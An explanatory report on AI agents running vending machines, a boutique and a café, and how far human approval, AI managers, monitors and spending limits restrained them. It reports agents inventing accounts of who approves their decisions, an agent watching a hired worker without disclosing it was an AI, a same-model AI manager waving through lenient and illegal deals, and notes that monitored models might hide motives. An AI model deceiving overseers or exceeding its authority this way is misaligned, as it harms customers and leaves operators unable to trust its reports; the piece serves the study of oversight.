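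Bengt was told only to make $100 or $1,000 (Backlund wasn't sure which). It signed up to TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, as both a worker and a customer, looking for a price difference to exploit. When the staff asked it to train a face-recognition model on them, it offered to buy Backlund something from Amazon if he would stand in front of the camera. The people watching Bengt were often the people it was dealing with, so they could notice odd behaviour without reading logs.

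That was less true when Bengt dealt with outsiders. *Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes how Bengt hired a man to assemble a gym, phoned him with instructions and watched him through its camera. Bengt didn't tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching, and Andon Labs' close watch on Bengt didn't prevent the omission. The company later recognised both faults and promised to ensure disclosure next time. The worker had guessed from the phone call that he was dealing with a bot and had no complaints.

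People watched Bengt, and it mostly did errands and experiments for its own developers, without the constant customer requests that Claudius faced. It therefore can't serve as the missing example of an unsupervised shop.

### Who reads the logs?

In August 2025, Andon Labs' network was still small enough for staff to read almost every conversation with customers, but they could not keep up with everything else the agents produced, including their reasoning, tool calls and messages to one another. The company therefore ran oversight agents alongside the shopkeepers, with instructions to report clear misbehaviour in real time. To save money, it showed each oversight agent only a short run of messages. The runs overlapped so that an incident would not be split between two agents.

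An oversight agent that sees so little often can't tell whether the shopkeeper is telling the truth. For example, if Claudius tells a customer that a parcel has arrived, the delivery record may be outside the messages the oversight agent can see. Andon Labs tried to address this by periodically giving a reasoning model much longer stretches of the logs and asking it to look for misbehaviour.

Andon Labs also tried to get the agents to reveal more about themselves. A scheduled daily message asked each agent to reflect on its goals and actions. The agents could also write notes that Andon Labs told them were private, but staff and the oversight systems read them. The company cautions that a more capable model might realise which of its writing people monitor and hide its real motives there.

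Petersson says the founders once sorted the logs in bulk by converting all the messages into vectors, lists of numbers that place similar texts near one another, and having a language model label the resulting groups. One group was religious and existential talk, which Claudius and Cash had sometimes kept up all night while the founders were asleep.

Backlund told Latent Space's hosts that the founders skim some of the logs and occasionally have models read them. "We're also probably missing some things," he said. There was more to read than in phase one, because Andon Labs now ran several branches of Claudius at once to handle different Slack conversations in parallel. The misbehaviour that the founders report presumably happened, but periods without reports may include misbehaviour that nobody noticed.

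Customers sometimes notice a problem first. People who tried to visit Andon Market on a weekend found it closed. Luna said it had decided to give the team a rest, but Backlund says it had lost track of its scheduling tool, which showed staff booked for those days.

### How much human help did the agents need?

Anthropic said its phase-two agents "still needed a great deal of human support". Some of this support was physical work, from which we can learn little about an agent's judgment. The rest involved getting the agents out of trouble with customers. Similarly, Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that no agent in its entire network had made a meaningful profit, despite regular intervention from staff.

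People often helped an agent by reminding it that it was supposed to make money and asking whether its plan was feasible. Andon Labs found that this helped counter customers' demands, and well-meaning customers sometimes did it too. At Anthropic, an employee who happened to be reading along told the agents that an onion contract they were about to make would be illegal, and they cancelled it. Nobody had appointed this employee as a check. A shop with the same tools and rules but less knowledgeable customers would have had less protection.

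Neither company has published the number of interventions or the hours its staff spent on them. Without those figures, readers can't tell how much of the improvement between phases came from better agents and how much from more human help, or whether Luna needs less help than Claudius did.

### Which decisions were Luna's?

In April 2026, a commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, asked for logs that separated human from AI decisions at the boutique. Luna replied in Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, thirteen days after the shop opened. Luna claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and to consult a "Board" about broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainties. It wrote that no human had approved in advance its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, its art consignment deals or its changes to staff schedules.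 It had reported a broken checkout tool to the Board because it couldn't work around the problem.

This is compatible with Moneywise's report if the orders were too small to count as significant. The post doesn't identify the Board's members or say how often they turned Luna down. It proposes a different test, whether Luna "owns the outcomes", and says that Luna does. But Luna told Sherwood News in an interview that Andon Labs owned the outcome. Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, according to PYMNTS.

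Other agents have given false accounts of their own oversight. One running on GPT-5 told Backlund that a script filled its Amazon cart and then paused for a human to place the order. A person did have to make the final purchase, but the script did not exist, and when Backlund questioned the agent, it made up the script's name and input settings. Another, running on gpt-oss-20b, told Petersson that a pricing team reviewed every change, then invented names for the team's four members. An agent's description of who approves its decisions is therefore poor evidence, even when part of it is true. A list of the orders that Andon Labs' staff approved, changed or refused would have answered the commenter, but Luna's post did not include one.

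## Did an AI manager restrain the AI shopkeeper?

Anthropic published rough counts of what Seymour Cash, the AI "CEO" managing Claudius, approved and refused, so outsiders can partly judge Cash by its decisions. Claudius gave far fewer discounts after Cash arrived, but Cash granted most requests for leniency it received, and the shop issued more refunds and store credits. The two agents also sometimes messaged each other all night in increasingly grand language, through a channel that existed only because Claudius had a manager. Anthropic concluded that pressure from the CEO "wasn't much help, and might even have been a hindrance".

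### How Cash was meant to work

To counter Claudius's leniency, the founders instructed Cash to be "super capitalistic" and always put profit first, Petersson told Latent Space. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, so only its instructions and tools could have made it stricter.

Cash set Claudius's targets as "objectives and key results", a format companies use to pair a goal with a number that shows whether it has been met. One target was to make no sales at a loss. The two agents also discussed strategy in their Slack channel.

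In one message that Anthropic published, Cash praised Claudius for revenue of $408.75, which it said was 208% of the target, and urged it to "build the empire". The message gave a third-quarter goal of $15,000, with $2,649.20 reached so far. Cash was supposed to keep track of the money, but it made a small mistake in calculating the remaining gap, giving $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

The same message required the CEO's approval for all financial decisions and barred Claudius from pricing anything at a margin under 50%. An item that cost $2 would have to sell for at least $4, if Cash counted margin as a share of the price. Anthropic doesn't say whether software enforced either rule, so Claudius may have been able to give a discount without asking.

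Claudius once brought up the approval rule only after someone objected to its plan. An employee reported shoplifting, and Claudius offered to make that employee its security officer for $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum. Claudius then replied that the CEO would have had to approve the job anyway.

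### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, so it refused about one request in nine. The number of refunds tripled, and store credits doubled.

Even a strict manager could approve 89% of requests if Claudius had learned to ask only when it had a good case. The rule may also have deterred bad requests that never entered the count. But refunds and store credits rose, which makes this reading less likely. Anthropic, which could see the requests, attributes both increases to Cash.

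A shop can give fewer discounts without giving up less money, because refunds also reduce its revenue. It loses $2.50 when it takes 25% off a $10 item and $10 when it refunds the full price, so one refund loses as much as four of those discounts. The table applies Anthropic's reported changes to two imaginary shops over a week. The shops differ only in how many discounts they gave before the manager arrived, and all the starting numbers and dollar amounts are invented.

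| Concession | Reported change | Shop A before | Shop A after | Shop B before | Shop B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts, $2 each | Down 80% | 20 ($40) | 4 ($8) | 100 ($200) | 20 ($40) |
| Free items, $10 each | Halved | 4 ($40) | 2 ($20) | 4 ($40) | 2 ($20) |
| Refunds, $15 each | Tripled | 3 ($45) | 9 ($135) | 3 ($45) | 9 ($135) |
| Store credits, $10 each | Doubled | 3 ($30) | 6 ($60) | 3 ($30) | 6 ($60) |
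| Total | | $155 | $223 | $315 | $255 |

The same percentage changes raise total concessions by $68 in shop A and lower them by $60 in shop B. Anthropic published neither the number nor the value of each kind of concession before Cash arrived, so readers can't tell which shop the real one resembled. It also didn't state how long the compared periods were.

The percentages also aren't adjusted for sales volume. Anthropic opened new machines during phase two, and if sales tripled, refunds might have tripled too without the shop becoming any more lenient. Discounts per sale would then have fallen by more than 80%.

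The fall in discounts had causes other than Cash. Anthropic says that better prompts for Claudius also helped curb unwise discounts, and that employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

The concessions that increased were ones a pricing rule would miss. If Claudius sells a $10 item at full price and refunds the money two days later, the original sale still meets the required margin. The approval rule also covered refunds and credits, but it relied on Cash's judgment, while the margin rule set a numerical minimum. Concessions seem to have shifted from discounts to refunds, but without the totals, outsiders can't tell whether the shop lost money as a result.

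The timing of the profits doesn't suggest that Cash helped either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results as showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits only from October. Cash's message about a third-quarter target suggests that Cash was in charge by September at the latest, if the target referred to calendar quarters. Anthropic says the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash, its CEO, though the models and tools changed over the same months.

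### How Claudius won exceptions

Backlund told Latent Space that Cash was very strict at first and watched the margins. Claudius would then say that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Cash would allow an exception. After enough back and forth, the two agents would agree on whatever they were discussing.

This helps to explain why Cash approved eight requests for every one it refused, despite being told to put profit above everything. A manager who allows exceptions has to be able to turn down a sympathetic story, and Claudius could always supply another and had hours to press its case. Customers also tested Cash's authority, through a disputed election at Anthropic and a coup in the newsroom, but in these everyday decisions Claudius persuaded Cash.

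The fall in discounts suggests that Cash influenced Claudius as well. Neither company has published enough of the agents' private channel to show how often each one changed its position. A log of each agent's first and last position on each request would show whether Cash mostly gave in or the two compromised.

### Overnight talk of "eternal transcendence"

In one overnight exchange that Anthropic published, Cash wrote "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and claimed that in 12 hours and 47 minutes the business had gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. The project's machines were on two continents, and $527 over that period is about $41 an hour.

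Claudius replied that this was the absolute pinnacle of achievement. It gave an "ultimate final" confirmation, repeated Cash's figures and added that it had 27 notes chronicling the journey. Each agent kept declaring the work complete, which prompted more congratulations from the other.

The agents in the simulated shops had escalated over small losses, whereas Cash and Claudius escalated over small gains. Backlund complained that they were "burning tokens", which cost money, by sending each other endless emojis. Neither Anthropic nor the founders mention a bad purchase or a neglected customer resulting from these nights, and the shop kept trading, so the episodes weren't meltdowns.

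In phase one, Claudius had no other agent to write to. It could still escalate, as it did when it wrote to Anthropic's security team, but it couldn't exchange congratulations with its manager all night. Anthropic and Andon Labs created the agents' Slack channel so that Cash could supervise Claudius, and that channel made this form of escalation possible.

Anthropic had reported similar behavior in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, after connecting two copies of the model and letting them talk freely. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank space in place of ordinary sentences.

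Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a condition that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. In an analysis of 200 such conversations, the word "eternal" appeared in all but one, about 54 times per conversation on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

Unlike those copies of Opus 4, which had no work to do, Cash and Claudius had a shop to run, but having a task doesn't fully prevent the drift. In automated tests where Anthropic gave Opus 4 a specific task or role, it entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. The shop's agents also kept some of their business vocabulary. Their overnight messages still listed revenue, duration and geography, though the numbers had come to mean very little.

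Cash and Claudius ran on Sonnet models, which may differ from Opus 4 in how easily they drift. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of later Anthropic tests, reports that consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). Haiku 4.5 talked most often about the conversation itself. A newer model might therefore avoid mysticism and still get stuck on another subject.

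When Anthropic gave the copies of Opus 4 a way to end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before they reached the spiritual stage. This suggests that letting agents end a conversation might be a simple safeguard, but Anthropic doesn't report trying it with Cash and Claudius. Anthropic says that more aggressive prompting eventually stopped Cash from rambling about spiritual matters all night. It didn't publish the new instructions or a count of such nights before and after, so readers can't tell how well the prompting worked.

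### Why didn't Cash hold firm?

Anthropic blames Claudius's softness on its training to be helpful, and the same kind of training may explain Cash's. Petersson told Latent Space that however hard the founders prompted the agents to behave otherwise, "deep down they are still helpful assistants". On this view, the instruction to maximise profit changed how Cash talked more than how it made decisions.

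If helpfulness was the cause, models with different training should give in less often. Petersson says newer models, which have had more reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for results), behave less like assistants. In the simulated shops, later Claude models even withheld refunds they had promised. This fits the helpfulness explanation, but newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways.

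Petersson adds that when the two agents talked for hours and their own messages filled their context windows, they converged on what he sees as their underlying character. This would explain why Cash started out strict and later softened, and why the strangest conversations ran overnight, when fewer customers were likely to interrupt with ordinary requests.

Research on conversations between AI agents gives this idea some support. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), AI buyers negotiated with AI sellers over cars, hotel rooms and business supplies. Some agents dropped their assigned role and began to speak for the other side. In one conversation, a customer's agent started proposing packages as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted one. Agents switched roles in 5–70% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of deal, starting on average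 between the seventh and eighth turns.

Buyers switched sides more often than sellers did. Instructions to represent only the customer's interests reduced the switching in some models but didn't end it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed in roughly two-thirds of conversations. Requiring every message to begin by stating the agent's role worked better, and the rate fell to about 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models tested. Restating its job in every reply to Claudius might also have kept Cash stricter, but nobody has reported trying this.

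*Echoing* tested buyers and sellers, and a manager might behave differently. When Shekkizhar and colleagues tested AI doctors and patients, they found much less role-switching and suggested that the doctor's clear authority might protect against it. Cash also had formal authority, but it still came to agree with Claudius. Perhaps a title in a prompt doesn't offer the same protection as a doctor's authority, which rests on knowing more than the patient.

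In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Two copies of the same model tended to settle into that model's typical way of talking, whatever the topic. This happened both when the copies argued opposite sides and when they had no sides to defend, so giving two copies different roles may do little to make them talk differently.

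In debates between different models, the opinions of the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models often drifted towards the middle, but Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout. Copies of the same model didn't simply push each other to extremes when they had no assigned sides. A full context window may have made it easier for Cash to give way, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some models keep their positions over 20 turns.

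### Would Cash have noticed Claudius's mistakes?

Anthropic also says that Cash shared many of Claudius's "deficiencies and blind spots" because the two ran on the same model. Even if Cash had remembered its instructions well, it could still have approved a bad plan if the flaw was one that both agents tended to miss.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models.

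When one model checks another, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own company. Two agents that run on the same model, like Cash and Claudius, should share even more mistakes, although different instructions will sometimes lead them to different answers.

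Cash may also have been lenient with Claudius because it was judging another AI like itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models for this sort of leniency. They compared a model's rating of an action it had just taken with its rating of the same action presented as new material from a user. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it was their own. In one test, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction planted in the code.

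But the leniency appeared when the conversation showed the action as something the model had already done. Telling a model that it had written something did not by itself cause the leniency. Claudius's requests presumably reached Cash as messages from someone else, which is closer to the setup that produced stricter ratings. The findings of Khullar and colleagues therefore count against the idea that Cash approved requests because it recognised a copy of itself.

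Khullar and colleagues' findings may still apply to Cash's earlier approvals. Once Cash had allowed an exception, that decision was part of its history, and Cash may have judged the exception too favourably when Claudius asked for a similar one. Khullar and colleagues didn't test a chain of approvals like this. An operator could test one by showing Claudius's later requests to a fresh copy of Cash that had not seen the earlier ones.

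### The onion contract

Both agents most clearly missed the same problem when a product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius about buying a large quantity of onions in January at a price set in advance. Neither Claudius nor Cash objected. Cash itself wrote to the engineer, called the price lock "brilliant", and drew up the terms. It was helping to sell the deal when its job was to ask whether the shop should make it.

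Cash had found a supplier that charged between $0.50 and $0.80 a pound and fixed the price at the midpoint, $0.65, or $260 for 400 pounds. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the shop and the engineer would settle the difference between the market price and $0.65. The shop would owe the engineer $60 if onions cost $0.80 by then, and the engineer would owe the shop $60 if they cost $0.50.

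The shop would have bet on onion prices with one of its own customers, without buying or selling any onions, and the terms gave it no profit for taking that risk. Cash had told Claudius not to accept a margin under 50%, and this deal had no margin. An agent that applied that rule could have turned the contract down without knowing any law.

The contract was also illegal under the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law. Another employee, who had been reading along, pointed this out, and Cash apologised for "the initial overreach". Most human shop managers wouldn't know this law either, but many would have wondered why a snack shop was trading onion futures and might have checked as a result.

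Shared blind spots explain the case well, because the second agent added enthusiasm but raised no new doubts. Helpfulness also explains it, since both agents tried to provide what a customer had asked for. A context window full of the agents' own conversation explains it less well, because Cash's published reply reads like an early response to a new request, with no sign that hours of private conversation had weakened its judgment.

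Human approval of purchases might not have stopped the contract in time either, because the shop was not buying anything when it made the agreement. It would have owed money only in January, and only if the price had risen.

A manager built on another company's model might have caught some errors that Cash missed, since models from different companies share fewer mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. But they also found that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike, so the advantage of using another company's model could shrink as models improve.

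### Procedures and a specialist helped more

Anthropic thinks making Claudius follow procedures did more for the business than giving it a boss. In phase one, when a customer asked for a new product, Claudius often immediately offered a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, it had instructions to check both with its research tools before replying. Customers then got higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic.

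Unlike Cash, these checks brought in facts from outside. If Claudius guesses that an item costs $8 and a supplier's website lists it at $14, Claudius can correct the guess. If it asks Cash instead, it gets another guess from the same model, unless Cash looks up the price. The procedure works even when both agents are too optimistic, as long as Claudius follows it and finds a reliable page.

Anthropic has not published a test that isolates the effect of the procedures. Claudius got better research tools at about the same time, and Anthropic says these also helped a lot. The judgment that procedures were among the most effective changes therefore rests on the operators' experience of running the shop. The operators also created Cash, their AI executive, so their preference for checklists over Cash is not obviously self-serving.

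The other successful addition was Clothius, an agent that designed custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. It had tools for placing images on products and ordering them. Clothius had no authority over Claudius and didn't review its decisions. Anthropic thinks it succeeded partly because the roles were clearly separate, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

Clothius's best-selling custom product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. From Anthropic's product charts, The Decoder estimates a profit margin above 40% on the stress balls and a loss of about 50% on hats with the shop's own brand name. Anthropic says it isn't sure why the hats sold so cheaply. Clothius evidently didn't judge prices reliably, even with a clear job.

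Clothius also made a profit on some kinds of tungsten cube, the product that had lost Claudius so much money in phase one. Part of the credit belongs to people, because the cubes became much easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and began to put the logos on them in-house.

Cash and Clothius are worth comparing because both were extra agents in the same business. Cash had to judge Claudius's decisions, with no obvious source of better judgment. Clothius had its own products and tools, so it could be useful without overruling anyone. The comparison is only suggestive, since there was only one version of each agent and merchandise may be easier to sell at a profit than snacks.

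### Cash and Claudius on newer models

By the time the founders spoke to Latent Space, Cash and Claudius were running on a newer Sonnet model, and Backlund said they had divided the work quite well. Cash now handled new projects, such as a mystery box it wanted to sell, while Claudius dealt with daily requests. Claudius had also become better at not pricing items too low, so it had less need for a manager to watch its margins.

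The agents now work together better, but this is little evidence of whether an AI manager can restrain a shopkeeper. Much of Cash's new role resembles Clothius's, with its own projects to run. If Claudius now asks for fewer unwise discounts, Cash could look more effective without refusing any more firmly. Backlund also said Andon Labs had explored different arrangements of agents "almost too little", and he gave no figures for refunds, credits or refusals under the newer model.

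Cash could fail to stop Claudius even when it tried. While the two agents were working out which of them should buy an item on Amazon, Cash told Claudius to step away because Cash would make the purchase itself. Claudius completed the order before reading that message, and its cheerful report that it had placed the order appeared directly below Cash's instruction.

Backlund said Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders, and that they would have to talk about its job. Petersson said the founders half expected Cash to fire Claudius. Unlike in the earlier cases of leniency, Cash had given a firm order and Claudius hadn't argued with it, so a stricter prompt for Cash would not have helped. To prevent the purchase, either the checkout would have had to wait for Cash's approval or Claudius would have had to check the channel before paying.

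## What did human approval and spending limits stop, and what got through?

In the published accounts of these shops, the only clear case of a reviewer rejecting an agent's proposed action involved an email. Orders for a games console, a live fish, many candles and 120 eggs for a café without a stove all got through. The losses were small, mainly because the budgets were small. Some losses involved no order, since an agent can also lose money by setting prices to zero, issuing store credit or running up its own computing bill.

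### Where someone can stop a purchase

Suppose a customer asks for something the shop doesn't stock. The agent finds a supplier, quotes a price, and either orders the item or asks a person to. Someone receives the parcel and puts the item on a shelf, where a customer buys it. The table shows the steps in such a purchase and who could stop it.

| Stage | Who or what can stop it | Cost of stopping it then |
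|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for the item | The agent, by declining | None |
| The agent quotes a price and date | Usually nobody, because the reply goes straight to the customer | – |
| The order is ready for payment | An approver, or software that enforces a limit | A broken promise, if the agent has made one |
| The goods are on their way | Anyone who can cancel in time | Perhaps a cancellation fee |
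| The goods arrive | The person who receives them | Return postage, or the full price if they can't go back |
| The goods are on sale | Software that enforces a minimum price | None |
| A customer takes them | Nobody, in a shop without locks | – |

An approver is most useful just before payment, when refusing does little harm. The one documented refusal came at a similar point, just before an email would have been sent. A customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked one of Andon Labs' vending agents to find new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing some. According to Andon Labs, the email failed human review and was never sent. The reviewer needed no special knowledge to see that licensing algorithms had nothing to do with running a snack machine, but many bad purchases are harder to recognise.

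### The newsroom's PlayStation, fish and wine

In the first version of the newsroom trial, Claudius researched products and added any reasonable purchase to an inventory dashboard, but the columnist Joanna Stern had to approve it. Claudius was strict at first. Stern's Wall Street Journal article quotes it refusing to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and objecting to requests for cigarettes and underwear.

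Only a handful of colleagues could write to Claudius until the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists, who haggled with the AI. Claudius then agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live betta fish and bottles of Manischewitz, a sweet kosher wine. All of them arrived, and Claudius gave them away.

Stern places these purchases in the first version, when the approval rule still applied. She writes that Claudius "approved" them, but doesn't say whether she approved them too or, if she did, why. Such goods can therefore arrive in a shop where a person is supposed to approve every purchase, but we can't tell from her account where the approval step failed or whether she considered it a failure.

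The size of the loss is also uncertain. Stern writes that Claudius, which started with a balance of $1,000, was more than $1,000 in the red. This could mean that the account was more than $1,000 below zero, in which case the starting balance had not capped spending, or that Claudius had lost roughly everything it was given. The article's headline puts the loss at only "hundreds of dollars". The staff returned the PlayStation, and the refund may explain the difference, but Stern gives no final balance.

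Claudius also offered to buy stun guns and pepper spray, and Stern says an order for fresh emu eggs almost happened. She doesn't report that any of these arrived. She may have refused the orders, or Claudius may never have tried to place them. She doesn't give a list of refused orders, which would be the best evidence that approval worked.

The $80 limit in the newsroom's second version would have stopped Claudius from buying the PlayStation 5 on its own, since the console costs several hundred dollars. It would not have stopped the betta fish or the bottle of Manischewitz, which usually cost well under $80. A price limit can stop an expensive mistake, but not a cheap purchase that makes no sense for a vending machine, such as a live fish.

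### What an $80 limit leaves open

Suppose Claudius spends the full $80 on each order, buying 40 cans of soda at $2 each. Twelve orders use $960 of its $1,000. It then sells half the cans at $3 each, restocks with the proceeds, and finally sets every price to zero.

| Step | Cash | Stock, at what it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 | $0 |
| Twelve orders of $80 | $40 | $960 |
| 240 cans sold at $3 | $760 | $480 |
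| Nine more orders of $80 | $40 | $1,200 |
| Prices set to zero, and customers take everything | $40 | $0 |

Claudius has spent $1,680 on stock without breaking the limit. It could spend more than its starting balance because sales refilled the account. The most damaging step, giving away $1,200 worth of soda, did not involve an order.

The limit caps how much Claudius can lose on any one order it places without approval, but it doesn't restrict the number of orders or what happens to the goods afterwards. Claudius could split a $400 bulk order into five $80 orders, though it couldn't split a single item such as a games console. Stern doesn't mention a weekly ceiling on total spending, which would help with repeated orders, or checkout software that rejects any price below cost, which would help with giveaways unless the agent could override it.

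In the first version of the newsroom trial, Claudius dropped all its prices to zero. In the second, Seymour Cash stopped the free promotion for a while, then accepted forged documents from a reporter and made everything free again. The $80 limit was in force by then, but it could not prevent losses on stock already in the cabinet.

An agent can also give away goods that the shop hasn't bought yet. During the "Happy Hour" in which one of Andon Labs' agents agreed to sell a Cybertruck for $1, it also sold store credit at $1 for every $50. One customer asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit itself. Andon Labs calls this a direct loss of $49,000. When it published the case, its seven machines had sold a little over $14,000 worth of goods in total.

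No supplier had received an order, so an approver who looked only at purchases would not have seen the credit. But the credit would cost the shop that much only if the customer could exchange it for goods, and a person made the final purchase at these machines. Andon Labs' staff could therefore still have limited the damage by refusing to spend the money, though this would have broken the agent's promise to a customer. After someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent eventually cancelled orders from it.

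### The boutique's candles

The most visible mistake at Andon Market, the San Francisco boutique, was ordering too many candles. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) appeared on 23 April, within about three weeks of the shop's opening. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes candles in all shapes, sizes and smells beside two boxes of an imitation Connect Four and four copies of a book about mushrooms.

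None of these reports establishes whether the candles counted as a "significant" purchase that needed approval. Luna has claimed to order stock without approval, but a San Francisco reporter quoted on Slashdot wrote in September that Luna needs people to "rubber stamp" any decision it makes. If the reporter is right, a person may have approved every candle purchase.

A reviewer who saw the candle orders one at a time could easily have had a good reason to approve each of them, since candles are a sensible thing for a gift shop to sell. The excess becomes obvious only to someone who adds up the orders or visits the shop. Backlund similarly said, in a remark that a trade blog reprinted in *when an ai agent opens a new store*, that Luna could do each task individually but perhaps lacked "a strategic element".

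Luna also applied for credit, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report, which attributes the claim to Andon Labs. The summary doesn't specify the amount, the lender's answer or whether anyone at the company had agreed to the application, so it doesn't show that Luna acted without approval.

Borrowing could undo a spending limit. An agent with $100,000 and a $20,000 loan can lose $120,000, and an approver who looks only at purchases may never see the loan application. The lender would then have to act as the check, but it would be judging whether the loan was safe for itself.

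The kind of card Luna has affects how firm its spending limit is. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the founders put the money in an account and gave Luna a debit card, but other reporters describe a corporate credit card. A bank will normally decline a debit card once the account is empty, whereas a credit card lets its holder run up a debt.

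### The café's eggs, tomatoes and napkins

Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, made mistakes that the baristas could spot at once. In its first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Willison quotes this from Andon Labs' own account.

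Fresh tomatoes also spoiled too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. Other orders included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves, nine litres of coconut milk and industrial-sized rubbish bags. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. The Oman Observer reported that the shelf held 10 litres of cooking oil, which a barista couldn't use for anything on Mona's menu.

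The Associated Press report *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) adds four first-aid kits to the list. Mona also bought far too much bread on some days. On others it missed the bakeries' order deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

None of these reports mentions anyone having to approve Mona's orders. Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, told Brooks that the team instructed Mona to run the café profitably, work out the operational details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. That suggests Mona had a lot of freedom over purchases, but it doesn't rule out approval for large ones.

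If anyone did approve the eggs, they didn't know or had forgotten that the café had no stove. A barista would have known, but someone at a desk elsewhere might have seen nothing odd about a café buying eggs. Who approves an order can therefore matter as much as whether anyone has to, and the person who will have to use the goods is often the best judge.

Petersson blames the ordering problems on Mona's limited context window. Once an old order drops out of the window, she says, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". This could explain duplicate orders, but not the egg order, which came from a mistake about the kitchen.

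If forgetting is the cause, a human approver who sees only the latest order lacks the same information as Mona. Software that showed current stock and recent orders next to each new request would help both. Approval would help less with bread orders, because the bakery's deadline leaves little time for someone to reply, and waiting could have made Mona miss it more often.

After some mistakes, Mona sent suppliers several emails marked "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. An approver could have spared the suppliers this extra work, which is part of why Willison objects to running the café without human review.

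### Orders that the agent never placed

Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona noticed over the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, and by autumn had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether. In November the only thing to eat was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. One barista said that groups came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

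A purchase gate can't catch an agent's decision not to order something, because the approver sees only the orders the agent asks to make. Someone would have to notice that the usual bun order was missing and ask why. The baristas noticed, but they don't seem to have been able to change the decision.

The café went from buying too much to buying too little, but this isn't clearly a case of displacement either, because no report describes a new check on Mona's spending in between. Andon Labs had also switched Mona from Google's Gemini to a newer OpenAI model, which may order differently. Or Mona may have overcorrected after seeing the waste.

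Luna's worst decisions as an employer were also often failures to act. According to Entrepreneur, citing a New York Times report, Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Employees turned up late 27 times, and Luna told them not to worry. Closing the shop lost a day's sales but required no spending, so a limit on Luna's card could not have prevented it.

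### How the two businesses stood by autumn 2026

Andon Market had lost about $13,000 by late April, according to *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, Accounting Today's reprint of the Bloomberg story. An early television report had put Luna's spending on stock at about $15,000 and its sales at $2,000. The difference is also $13,000, so the reported loss may count all unsold stock as worthless. Luna calculated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to break even, but sales of $2,000 over two or three weeks come to less than $150 a day.

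Later reports conflict on how much money the shop had left. Entrepreneur reported that it was $62,000 down after four months, which would leave $38,000 of the original $100,000. But the shop's monitors showed $60,000 left when the reporter quoted by Slashdot visited in September. The two reports may count different costs. Five months' rent at $7,500 would make up $37,500 of the $40,000 fall shown on the monitors, leaving only $2,500 for stock and other expenses. Andon Labs therefore probably pays the rent from elsewhere, and the project has probably cost more than the monitors show.

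The café began with more than $21,000. Brooks reported that by 11 May it had made over $5,700 in sales since opening in mid-April and had less than $5,000 left. The café had spent much of the money on one-time setup costs, so the unwanted napkins and tomatoes can't account for most of the drop.

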